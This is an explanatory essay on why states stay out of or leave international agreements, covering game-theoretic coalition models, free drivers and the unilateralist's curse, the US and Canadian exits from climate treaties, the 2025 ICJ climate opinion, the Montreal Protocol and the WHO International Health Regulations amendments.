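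Game theory allows a way around this. If states deal with one another indefinitely and are patient enough, the threat of ending cooperation forever can keep any number of them cooperating. Barrett rejects such threats because governments that meet and talk can always agree to start again, and would all be better off if they did. When he excludes threats that the parties would want to renegotiate, the repeated model also allows at most four states to sustain full cooperation at these costs. The pessimistic result therefore depends on how easily governments can revive a treaty after it collapses. If they believed they could not revive it, a larger group might keep cooperating.

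The model also implies that cooperation falls furthest short where it would be worth most. Changing only the cost of acting gives these results for ten states:

| Cost to a state that acts | Stable number of members | Total gain if all ten act | Total gain the coalition achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 65 | 26 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When acting costs 9.5, all ten states join because the treaty is barely worthwhile and one departure would end it. In one of Barrett's own examples, 150 states sustain full cooperation at a cost of 149 each, for a net gain of 1 each. Wide membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much. Only 3.5 per cent of the treaties in Helfer's count had ever lost a party, perhaps partly because many of them require little beyond what states would do anyway.

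The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that states are identical, that each acts fully or not at all, that every extra contribution is worth the same, and that members always comply. Real states differ a good deal, which can help because those with the most to gain can pay others to take part. Members can also adjust their efforts by degrees. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies related models to disease, in which a coalition responds to a departure by doing somewhat less, and this hurts both the leaver and the remaining members. We therefore can't use the model to predict that a real treaty will have four members. The more general lesson is that a state will stay out if it expects the others to carry on without it.

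### Penalties on outsiders

A penalty can remove the incentive to leave. With all ten states in the treaty, each nets 6.5. A state that leaves gets 9, because the other nine continue to act. It gains 2.5 because it avoids a cost of 3.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own action. If outsiders face a penalty of at least 2.5, nobody gains by leaving. When every government expects the penalty to be enforced, the members never have to impose it.

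This calculation assumes that the penalty is credible, costs its imposers nothing, and provokes no retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that real penalties meet these conditions. Severe trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, so harsher threats tend to be less believable. The penalty must also apply to members that break the rules, or states will join and do nothing. Negotiators who foresee such a penalty may weaken the treaty's duties so that nobody incurs it.

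Penalties work better in trade disputes. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization found unlawful. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The European Union could aim its tariffs at the United States alone, but no group of countries can withhold a stable climate from one government. Treaty designers therefore look for something they can withhold. The ozone treaty uses trade, and some proposals for AI would use advanced chips.

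The size of the penalty may also depend on how many states impose it. Suppose each member of the ten-state treaty can impose a loss of 0.4 on each outsider. An outsider facing six members loses 2.4, less than the 2.5 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. If there were seven members, it would lose 2.8 by staying out, so it would join. The original coalition of four is still stable, but so is a treaty with all ten. Negotiators can avoid getting stuck at four by having the treaty take effect only once enough states have ratified it.

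*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports an experiment in which groups of players could make low tariffs conditional on contributing to a public good. Some groups could impose this link with a single vote, while others needed a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile for the rest. Groups tried the link more often when one vote was enough, but they coordinated more successfully and were better off overall under the majority rule. The majority rule's advantage was greatest where trade offered little leverage, which suggests that governments with weak penalties have the most reason to agree on them jointly.

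Retaliation is harder to deal with. The economist William Nordhaus analysed a "climate club" whose members adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from outsiders. He assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg argue that this promise isn't credible. In their model, when outsiders can retaliate, the link to trade either fails or allows two outcomes, in which either everyone joins or nobody does. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (2015), Eichner and Pethig found in simulations that an embargo on outsiders could stabilise an agreement, but could also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how much the countries differed.

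### When one state can act for everyone

In the cases so far, the absent state does harm by failing to contribute, but it can also do harm by acting. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) contrasts the free rider, who does too little because acting is expensive, with a "free driver", who does too much because acting is cheap. The main example is spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, the technology in Ruritania's treaty. Weitzman cites a rough estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming this way would cost $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford.

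States would want different amounts of cooling. If nobody can stop or reverse the spraying, the world gets the highest level of cooling that any state prefers. The formula is the same maximum as in the best-effort case, except that *x* is now a state's preferred level. Many states would think the maximum is too much.

Suppose that ten equally populous states prefer cooling of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 degrees. Without a binding rule, the state that wants the most cooling sprays until it reaches 0.9. Weitzman suggests, admittedly somewhat arbitrarily, that each unit of excess cooling should count three times as heavily as a unit of shortfall. Weighting excess at 0.75 and shortfall at 0.25 and adding up the gaps for all ten states gives a total loss of about 3.4 at 0.9 degrees, 1.1 with no spraying, and 0.9 at 0.2 degrees, the best level. In this example, a complete ban is much better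 than leaving each state free to choose.

Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which an increase needs three-quarters support and a decrease needs only a quarter. In the example, the vote settles on 0.2 degrees because only seven of the ten states would vote to go higher and only two would vote to go lower. This result depends on every state weighing excess and shortfall in the same way. It also requires the state that wants 0.9 degrees to obey the vote, and Weitzman concedes that binding international votes have very few precedents. If that state could opt out, the vote would restrain only states that wanted less cooling than it did.

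A free driver wants something different from its neighbours, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) shows that a similar problem arises even when everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose that several governments can each launch a harmful project, and that each judges it independently and sometimes wrongly. The project goes ahead if just one government is overoptimistic. If each of *N* governments has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one of the paper's examples *p* is about 16 per cent, so the probability is about 50 per cent with four governments. With twenty it would be 97 per cent.

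Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone able to act alone become more reluctant to do so as the number of others who could act grows. A government alone in favour of acting should suspect that it has overestimated the benefits. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, stresses that the basic result assumes naive actors who learn nothing from others' restraint. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support a general rule against acting alone, and adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. The objection has some force for inventions or disclosures that turned out well, but less for a project whose worst outcome is global and irreversible, because no later success could make up for it.

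Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem. If any one state can block a good project, the most pessimistic government decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues give as examples the Security Council veto and treaties that every signatory must ratify. It therefore makes sense to require unanimity before allowing something dangerous, but it is a poor way to start a programme of protection.

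### Independent risks

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also gives the risk of accidents. Suppose each actor outside a safety regime has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a global disaster, independently of the others. The chance that one such actor causes no disaster in ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, so the risk is about 10 per cent. With five such actors, the exponent rises to 50 and the ten-year risk to 39 per cent. With ten actors, the risk is 63 per cent.

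Bringing in the last outsider reduces the risk more than bringing in the first. If one of ten uncontrolled actors accepts controls that make it perfectly safe, the ten-year risk falls by about 4 percentage points, from 63.4 to 59.5 per cent, because any of the other nine could still cause the disaster. If only one uncontrolled actor remains and it accepts the same controls, the risk falls by 10 points, to zero.

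Real controls are imperfect. If they reduce each actor's yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, ten controlled actors together still carry a ten-year risk of about 10 per cent. If one actor abandons the controls, the combined risk rises to 17 per cent, and that actor poses more risk than the other nine combined. The regime still helps a great deal, since the risk without it would be 63 per cent.

The figures above assume that the actors fail independently. They are too high if all the actors use the same flawed equipment and would fail in the same year or not at all, because five would then be no more likely to cause a disaster than one. If the actors are racing one another and neglect safety to keep up, each additional actor makes the others more dangerous, and the figures are too low.

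### Threats that mix the types

Most threats fit more than one model, so a state's absence can be harmless for one duty and disastrous for another. Climate change follows the sum rule for emissions and the free-driver model for spraying particles into the atmosphere. A medium-sized country that leaves an emissions treaty changes the total only a little, but the same country could cool the whole planet by spraying particles on its own.

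Infectious disease involves all three of Hirshleifer's rules. Eradication depends on the weakest national programme, while a vaccine may need only one successful laboratory. When treatments reduce the number of infectious people in each country, the total benefit is closer to a sum of the national efforts. Early warning depends on the country where the outbreak begins, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

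Asteroid deflection is mainly a best-effort problem, though it raises the question of who may change an asteroid's course on everyone's behalf. In AI, one good safety method could help every developer if its inventors share it. The danger from developers who ignore safety rules, however, is closer to the model of independent risks.

A treaty on any of these threats could therefore make some duties easy to leave and others hard. Negotiators would have to write those differences into the text, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention normally requires a withdrawing party to leave the whole treaty.

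## Climate treaties and the duties that remain outside them

Greenhouse gases from every country mix in one atmosphere, so a state outside the climate treaties does harm roughly in proportion to its emissions. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), the Kyoto Protocol (1997) and the Paris Agreement (2015) are meant to limit total emissions. A state can leave any of them on a year's notice. Canada has left Kyoto, and the United States has left Paris twice and is now leaving the Framework Convention. The duties that such a state still owes other states were unclear until July 2025, when the International Court of Justice addressed them.

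### What the treaties require

The climate convention's obligations are mostly general. Its parties must adopt policies to limit emissions, report what they emit and cooperate in adapting to warming. Richer countries, listed in an annex, must take the lead and help poorer ones pay. The text mentions a target for the richer countries to return to 1990 emissions by 2000, but the United States insisted that the target should not be legally binding, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

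The Kyoto Protocol added binding caps on the emissions of most developed countries for 2008 to 2012, which would have brought the group's total about 5 per cent below its 1990 level. China, India and other developing countries had no caps, which is the main reason the United States never ratified it. A smaller group accepted caps for 2013 to 2020. The protocol remains in force, but no country has agreed to caps for the years since.

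Under the Paris Agreement, each party writes its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to submit a more ambitious one every five years. Submitting a plan is an obligation of result, so a party that sends nothing is in breach. Carrying out the plan is an obligation of conduct, which a party breaches only if it doesn't try hard enough. A country that promises a 30 per cent cut in emissions, takes serious measures and achieves 25 per cent may still have complied.

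The Court held in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) that parties have only limited discretion over the content of their plans, because the plans together must be capable of achieving the agreement's goals. Many governments had thought the content was entirely up to them. The Court also held that the primary temperature goal is now 1.5 degrees of warming. But no agreed formula divides the necessary cuts among countries, so it is still hard to show that any one plan is too weak.

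### Canada's exit from Kyoto

The three treaties have almost the same exit clause. A state cannot give notice during its first three years as a party. After that it can leave without giving reasons, and the exit takes effect a year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice.

Canada had accepted a cap under the Kyoto Protocol of 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but by 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and said that buying enough foreign emission credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice on 15 December, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the period covered by its cap ended.

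The timing mattered because the cap applied to the five-year total, which the protocol's compliance body would check only afterwards. Canada therefore had no breach of its cap to answer for when it left. Yearly caps would have prevented this. The penalty for staying in and missing the target was weak anyway. For each tonne over its cap, a country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its allowance in the next period, and Canada had already said it would not accept a cap for that period. Japan and Russia also refused new caps but stayed in the protocol.

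### The American exits

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Parties could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, so he had to wait until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement.

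The three-year wait and one-year notice period add up to one US presidential term. Together they kept the United States in the agreement for nearly all of Trump's first term. By the time he returned to office in January 2025, the wait had expired and only the notice period still applied. The second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, according to a timeline by Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. Iran, Libya and Yemen are the only other countries outside the agreement.

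On 7 January 2026 Trump also directed withdrawal from the climate convention, which no country had tried to leave before. According to the United Nations (2026), the treaty's depositary, the United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 and its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. Until then the United States remains bound and may revoke its notice.

A state that leaves the convention also leaves Kyoto and Paris, but it can leave either of those and stay in the convention. The United States had already left Paris when it gave notice in February 2026 that it was leaving the convention, so the link matters mainly if it wants to rejoin Paris, which is open only to parties to the convention.

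The exit changes little at first, because the United States had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it failed to submit its required emissions report and sent no delegation to the annual climate conference. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) reports that American dues normally make up about 22 per cent of the convention secretariat's core budget, and that Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover the shortfall. The missing emissions data are harder to replace than the money. Outside researchers can estimate carbon dioxide from energy use fairly well as long as the government publishes energy statistics, but other gases and emissions from farming and land use are much harder to estimate.

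A powerful state can also obstruct cooperation from outside a climate treaty. In 2025, governments were negotiating a plan to cut shipping emissions at the International Maritime Organization, which the United States has not left. The United States threatened governments that supported the plan with tariffs and their negotiators with visa restrictions, and the governments delayed the plan. The American share of world emissions doesn't measure this kind of harm.

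The legal position has not changed since, despite a shift in politics. After Democratic victories in the November 2026 congressional elections, American lawmakers and governors at that month's climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, promised a return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). They cannot rejoin on the country's behalf, and the exit from the convention was still due in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*).

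Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had told Carbon Brief that the talks would probably go better without Trump's negotiators. The conference in Antalya gives this little support, since the dispute over fossil fuels arose without the United States there. *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that the conference ended without an overarching agreement after the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. Governments did agree on 36 separate items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

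### How a state gets back in

Rejoining the treaties is easy. A state becomes a party to the convention 90 days after depositing its instrument, and to the Paris Agreement 30 days after depositing another. An American president who acted on taking office on 20 January 2029 could return the country to the convention on 20 April and to Paris on 20 May. The three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal would then apparently restart, since it runs from the date each treaty takes effect for the party. It would expire in spring 2032, so a successor who opposed the treaties could give notice on taking office in January 2033.

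American law is less clear. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, but does not specify who may end one. In 1979, in *Goldwater v. Carter*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan by himself. Presidents have since withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and the mainstream view is that they may do so if international law permits the withdrawal and neither the terms of the Senate's consent nor an act of Congress restricts it.

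Scholars disagree more about whether a president can also rejoin alone. The Senate approved the convention in 1992 without opposition, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues that this consent still holds. Oona Hathaway of Yale agrees that the case is strong, pointing out that the United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and that President Carter rejoined without asking Congress. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks a new Senate vote is necessary and sees "no way back now". Michael Gerrard of Columbia notes that no court has tested Galbraith's theory.

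If Depledge is right, a president can withdraw the United States from the convention without the Senate, but rejoining would require the votes of 67 senators. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and President Biden rejoined it the same way, but both could do so only because the country was still in the convention. Leaving the convention changed little in 2026, but it may be the hardest exit to reverse.

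### The Court's opinion on states outside the treaties

The request for the Court's opinion began with a campaign that 27 law students started in 2019, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates*. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, took up the campaign, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires of states on climate change. In its written comments, the United States (2024) placed these obligations "first and foremost" in the UN climate treaties. If those treaties contained all the international law on climate change, a state that left them all would have no remaining climate obligations.

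The Court unanimously held that the treaties do not displace customary law, which binds every state to the no-harm rule and to a duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. It found that the no-harm rule covers the climate even though no one country's emissions cause the damage alone, because their accumulation creates the risk. Governments could otherwise have argued that a rule that began with a case about a single smelter did not suit a problem with billions of sources.

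Under the duty to cooperate, as explained in paragraphs 304 to 308 of the opinion, states "are not required to conclude treaties", but they must make good-faith efforts to arrive at some suitable form of collective action. On climate, they must agree on genuine forms of cooperation, such as those in the Paris Agreement. They must also work together towards concrete targets for cutting emissions, or at least a method for working out what each state should contribute. The duty applies to all states, but its extent depends chiefly on each state's responsibilities and capabilities.

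The Court called the climate a common concern and concluded that cooperation is "a legal obligation". A state may choose how to regulate its emissions, but it may not use this freedom as an excuse for failing to cooperate, or treat its efforts as voluntary and exempt from examination by others. The Court added that states must judge whether the existing treaties still serve their purpose, and may have to conclude further ones.

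In paragraphs 309 to 315, the Court connects these duties to the treaties. Full compliance in good faith with the climate treaties, as the Court interprets them, suggests that a party is also substantially meeting its customary duties. This is only a presumption, because the two sets of obligations are independent. Customary duties are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the treaties. A non-party that cooperates with the treaty members in an equivalent way may, "in certain instances", also be meeting its customary duties. A non-party that does not cooperate has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to those duties.

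Suppose that Ruritania leaves all three treaties but continues to publish targets like those of similar countries, passes laws to meet them, reports its emissions and helps poorer states adapt. It no longer has to meet the treaties' deadlines or attend their meetings, but it has a good argument that it still complies with customary international law. If instead it stops reporting, repeals its emission limits and refuses to discuss the subject, it has to prove that it is still taking proper care. Under the Court's reasoning, compliance depends on what a state does after leaving, and the Court did not say that leaving is itself unlawful.

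The sentence about the burden of proof is the most novel part. Normally the state that alleges a breach must prove the facts. The Court applied that rule to Argentina in the 2010 pulp mill case and refused to reverse it on grounds of precaution. In 2025 it gave little explanation for treating an uncooperative non-party differently, although one obvious reason is that a state that stops reporting keeps the best evidence to itself. The sentence could also be read more narrowly, to mean that such a state loses only the presumption that treaty members enjoy and that an accuser must still present a case first. Only a ruling in an actual dispute would settle which reading is right.

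The table applies the opinion and the treaties to the United States, assuming that it does not revoke its notice.

| Duty | Source | Position of the United States after 27 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Submit and update a climate plan | Paris Agreement | Free since 27 January 2026 |
| Report national emissions | Climate convention | Free, but still responsible for reports it failed to make as a party |
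| Help finance poorer countries' efforts | Climate convention and Paris Agreement | Free of the treaty duties |
| Cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases | Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol | Bound |
| Use due diligence to prevent significant climate harm | Custom | Bound, on the Court's view, which the United States disputes |
| Cooperate in good faith on climate | Custom | Bound, on the Court's view, which the United States disputes |

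### What the opinion adds in practice

Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one did not apply the law to any particular country, but it is still strong evidence of what the law is. In *World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations* (2025), written for the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service accepts that many of the obligations the opinion identifies apply to the United States.

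A bigger difficulty is working out what the main duty requires. Due diligence depends on a state's capabilities, the available science and current international standards, and the Court conceded that applying it may be complex. Some parts are fairly definite. States must assess the climate effects of particularly significant projects before approving them, and consulting other governments is especially warranted when a state changes its policy on exploiting fossil fuels in a way that affects collective efforts. But none of this specifies how much a country must cut its emissions. In response to a complaint, the United States could point out that its emissions have fallen since 2005. Critics would answer that such a rich country must do far more, and the Court's opinion supports them on the principle but does not specify how much more.

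The International Court of Justice held that these duties are owed to all states (*erga omnes*), but a state that wants to sue over a breach still needs a court with jurisdiction. Fewer than half of the UN's members accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case, and China and Russia have no general acceptance in force. The climate convention lets parties accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about it, but hardly any have. Otherwise, a party can demand conciliation, which ends in a recommendation. Once the United States leaves the convention, other states will no longer be able to demand conciliation with it over later disputes under the treaty.

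On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it, as IISD's *UN initiates follow up to ICJ opinion on climate change* (2026) reports. The United States told the Assembly that such a broad rule would interfere with each state's right to manage its own energy policy. It had earlier asked other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the draft, according to The Independent's *Trump administration urges nations to call for the withdrawal*.

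The vote overstates how many governments accept the Court's reasoning. Britain voted in favour, but its representative, Young, said in *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution* that it still had reservations about applying customary law to climate protection. India abstained. Its representative, Gahlot (2026), said in *Adoption of the Resolution on the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion* that India's obligations "arise only from outcomes adopted under the UNFCCC process", meaning the convention and the treaties under it. She also objected that the resolution could expose national climate plans to court scrutiny. Saudi Arabia likewise argued that states owe what they have consented to in legal instruments, according to a machine-generated record of the debate, UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026).

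These objections matter because India, Russia and the United States are three of the four largest national emitters. If the relevant custom is the general no-harm rule, the objections come too late. If a separate rule for the climate is still forming, they may prevent it from binding the objectors, or from forming at all. The Court took the first view, which is stronger because governments have accepted for decades that they must prevent serious damage across borders and made no exception for gases. The duty to agree on collective targets is newer and has less state practice behind it, so a government contesting part of the opinion has its best arguments there.

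Supporters also had to weaken the resolution to win more votes, dropping a proposed register of climate damage, according to Associated Press' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026). The Secretary-General will report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, but Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) criticizes the follow-up for ruling out any assessment of whether particular states comply. At the climate conference in Belém in 2025, Saudi Arabia called any mention of the opinion in the final texts a "red, red line", according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*.

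National courts have been more receptive to the opinion. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that judges cited it in ruling that the Dutch government was not doing enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island it governs. Down To Earth's *US opposes, India and 27 nations abstain* quotes Natalie Jones, a policy adviser, who counted at least two judgments reflecting the opinion within six months. But the Netherlands belongs to all three climate treaties, and its government generally obeys its courts. So far the opinion has had most effect where a state was already bound and cooperating. It has not visibly changed the conduct of the state whose absence matters most.

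### How the Montreal Protocol differs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. It requires parties to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, along with other damaging chemicals. Every UN member has joined and none has left. World production of CFCs has fallen almost to nothing, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, the protocol has slowed warming.

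Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list without ratification. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, provided they include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. The adjustment binds every party six months after official notification, and even those that voted against it cannot reject it. The original text required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. The parties have so far adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that knows the others can outvote it has more reason to compromise. The climate convention's parties have never agreed on voting rules for most decisions, so a few objections were enough to block the final text in Antalya.

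Adding a new chemical still takes an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. A party that dislikes an adjustment can also leave on a year's notice, once it has been under the CFC limits for four years. But the protocol bars members from trading listed chemicals with non-parties and from importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. These bans don't apply to a non-party that submits data and satisfies the members that it fully complies with the limits. The Court's climate opinion also lets a non-party show that its conduct matches the members'. A non-party that fails to show this faces trade restrictions under the ozone treaty, but under the climate opinion it only lacks a legal argument that it may never need in court.

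The protocol succeeded partly because its costs were unusually low compared with its benefits. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted CFC sprays in the 1970s, before any treaty. In the late 1980s the American environment agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of roughly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of more than $1 trillion. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but the benefits would have exceeded the costs even if the estimates contained large errors. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits because it expected to sell the substitutes and did not want rules that applied only at home. The richest countries therefore did not face the problem in Barrett's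 coalition model, where no state gains by acting alone.

But in 1987 many substitutes were not yet cheap or even on sale. Companies invested in them partly because the treaty guaranteed a market and its adjustments kept bringing the deadline forward. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found that they could use water instead or skip the cleaning. The treaty therefore helped lower the costs of substitution, which later made its rules look easy to follow.

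Low costs also don't explain why the treaty became universal. Poorer countries with growing refrigerator industries had less to gain from early action, and factories could have moved to any country that stayed out. South Korea, a large exporter, joined in 1992 partly because of the trade limits. Taiwan could not join but applied the controls anyway to protect its exports. China and India held out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs. No one can say precisely how much the trade limits achieved, because nearly every country joined before members had much reason to use them, and some might have joined without the threat. Still, the South Korean and Taiwanese decisions suggest that the threat worked.

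The most plausible account of the CFC phase-out is that the prospect of affordable substitutes led the main producers to want a ban, trade limits and funding brought in the rest, and binding adjustments sped up the phase-out. Climate policy has some affordable substitutes, now that solar power and batteries have become cheap, but less of the trade pressure, funding and binding adjustments. Only a few industries made or used CFCs, whereas fossil fuels go into almost everything countries trade, so threats to restrict trade are less credible. Nor do substitutes compensate a state that depends on oil exports. In 2018 the European Commission announced that the European Union would sign no trade agreements with countries that had not ratified the Paris Agreement. In July 2025 the EU struck a tariff deal, looser than a full trade agreement, with the United States, which had given notice of its exit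 from Paris six months earlier. The EU's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which began to apply in 2026, depends on the emissions from making the goods, regardless of whether the exporting country belongs to Paris.

The ozone treaty's climate rules show how much substitutes matter. The 2016 Kigali Amendment requires states that ratify it to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses and trap heat without harming the ozone layer. The United States ratified it in 2022 with bipartisan support in the Senate and the backing of American manufacturers, who were ready to sell substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons.

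## Pandemic rules and the right to reject them

Parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot reject an adjustment once the others have adopted it. The World Health Organization (WHO) also makes rules that bind its members without ratification, but each member can reject them within a fixed time. The rules cover outbreaks that may cross borders, and other countries depend on the place where the disease appears to warn them promptly. The United States rejected the latest changes to the rules in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

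### Silence counts as consent

WHO's 1946 constitution gives the World Health Assembly, made up of member states, two ways to make binding law. Under Article 19, the Assembly can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but the treaty binds only the states that later accept it. Under Article 21, it can adopt regulations by a simple majority on five technical subjects, including "sanitary and quarantine requirements". Article 22 reverses the usual rule of consent by bringing these regulations into force, after due notice, for every member except those that reject them or make reservations within the time stated in the notice.

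WHO's founders wanted rules that could keep up with medicine and transport. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, cite a 1952 WHO document that contrasts the new power with the "cumbrous procedure" of special conferences and ratifications. The old procedure had left nine agreements dating from 1926 to 1946, and a state could belong to some and not others. The Assembly has used Article 21 for only two sets of regulations, one standardising the names of diseases and causes of death and one on controlling the spread of disease, called the International Health Regulations since 1969.

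By the 1990s these regulations covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. After the SARS outbreak, the Assembly rewrote them in 2005 to cover any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its source. No member rejected the new version, which took effect in June 2007. It now has 197 parties, a few of which, such as Liechtenstein and the Holy See, don't belong to WHO.

### How a state rejects an amendment or reserves

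Under Article 59, governments have ten months to respond after the director-general notifies them that the Assembly has adopted an amendment. The amendment takes effect two months after that period ends. TASR's *Slovak Government Backs Rejection of IHR Revision* lists a government's four options. It can accept the amendment by not responding, reject it, make a reservation, or declare that it needs more time. The declaration allows up to twelve extra months to change national laws. Croatia made one for the 2024 amendments.

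Under Article 61, a state that rejects an amendment by notifying the director-general in time is not bound by it and remains bound by the version it had already accepted. The state does not have to give reasons or get anyone's approval, and it can withdraw the rejection at any time.

A reservation takes longer, because Article 62 lets the other parties object. Switzerland accepted the 2024 amendments except for a duty to be able to address misinformation during an emergency, which it thought might conflict with freedom of expression. Other parties had three months to object. A reservation of this kind stands unless at least a third of them do. If a third object, the director-general asks the state to withdraw the reservation. If the state refuses, the Assembly votes on whether the reservation is compatible with the purpose of the regulations. A state that loses the vote remains bound by the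 old text until it withdraws its reservation.

Under the default rules of treaty law, each party decides for itself whether to accept a reservation. Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, the parties decide together, and blocking a reservation requires objections from at least a third of them. In 2006 the United States reserved the right to apply the regulations in line with its federal system, which leaves much of public health to the states. It also declared that it would not report risks abroad if doing so would hamper its armed forces. Iran objected that this put national interests above the regulations, but one objection was far short of the required third.

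Oddly, a government can reject the whole package on its own authority but needs the tolerance of other states to drop a single clause. It must also decide early, because a late rejection has no effect and the regulations give a WHO member no right to leave them afterwards.

The current deadlines date from 2022, when the Assembly cut the time for rejecting an amendment from eighteen months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so they kept the old deadlines and had until 19 March 2026 to respond to the 2024 amendments. All other states had until 19 July 2025. As a result, several versions of the regulations are in force at once.

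| What the state did | Example | Text that binds it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both sets of amendments | France | The regulations as amended in 2024 |
| Accepted the 2022 set, rejected the 2024 set | United States | The 2005 regulations with the shorter deadlines |
| Rejected both sets | Slovakia | The 2005 regulations with the original deadlines |
| Accepted both sets, with a reservation | Switzerland | The 2024 text without the reserved clause, if the reservation stands |

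States that rejected the 2024 amendments still have their older duties during a pandemic. These states have not accepted the new level of alert that the amendments created, the "pandemic emergency". But every pandemic emergency is by definition also a "public health emergency of international concern", the alert already in the 2005 text.

### Who rejected the 2024 amendments

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Besides the new alert, they require each party to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also commit states to help one another obtain vaccines and other health products, as far as their own laws and resources allow. A new mechanism is meant to coordinate funding. A committee of all the parties, which has no power to punish, will discuss how well the rules are working.

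The United States had helped to start this process by proposing a broad set of amendments in January 2022, including the shorter deadlines, and it served as a vice-chair of the negotiations. In *The International Health Regulations and the U.S* (2024), the American health policy organisation KFF expected American obligations to change little.

By November 2025, eleven states had rejected the amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) did so on procedural grounds, because their parliaments had not yet approved the text. Germany's rejection reached WHO on 14 July 2025. Two days later its cabinet approved the bill to accept the amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The number of rejections therefore greatly overstates the opposition,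 and the shorter deadline probably increased it.

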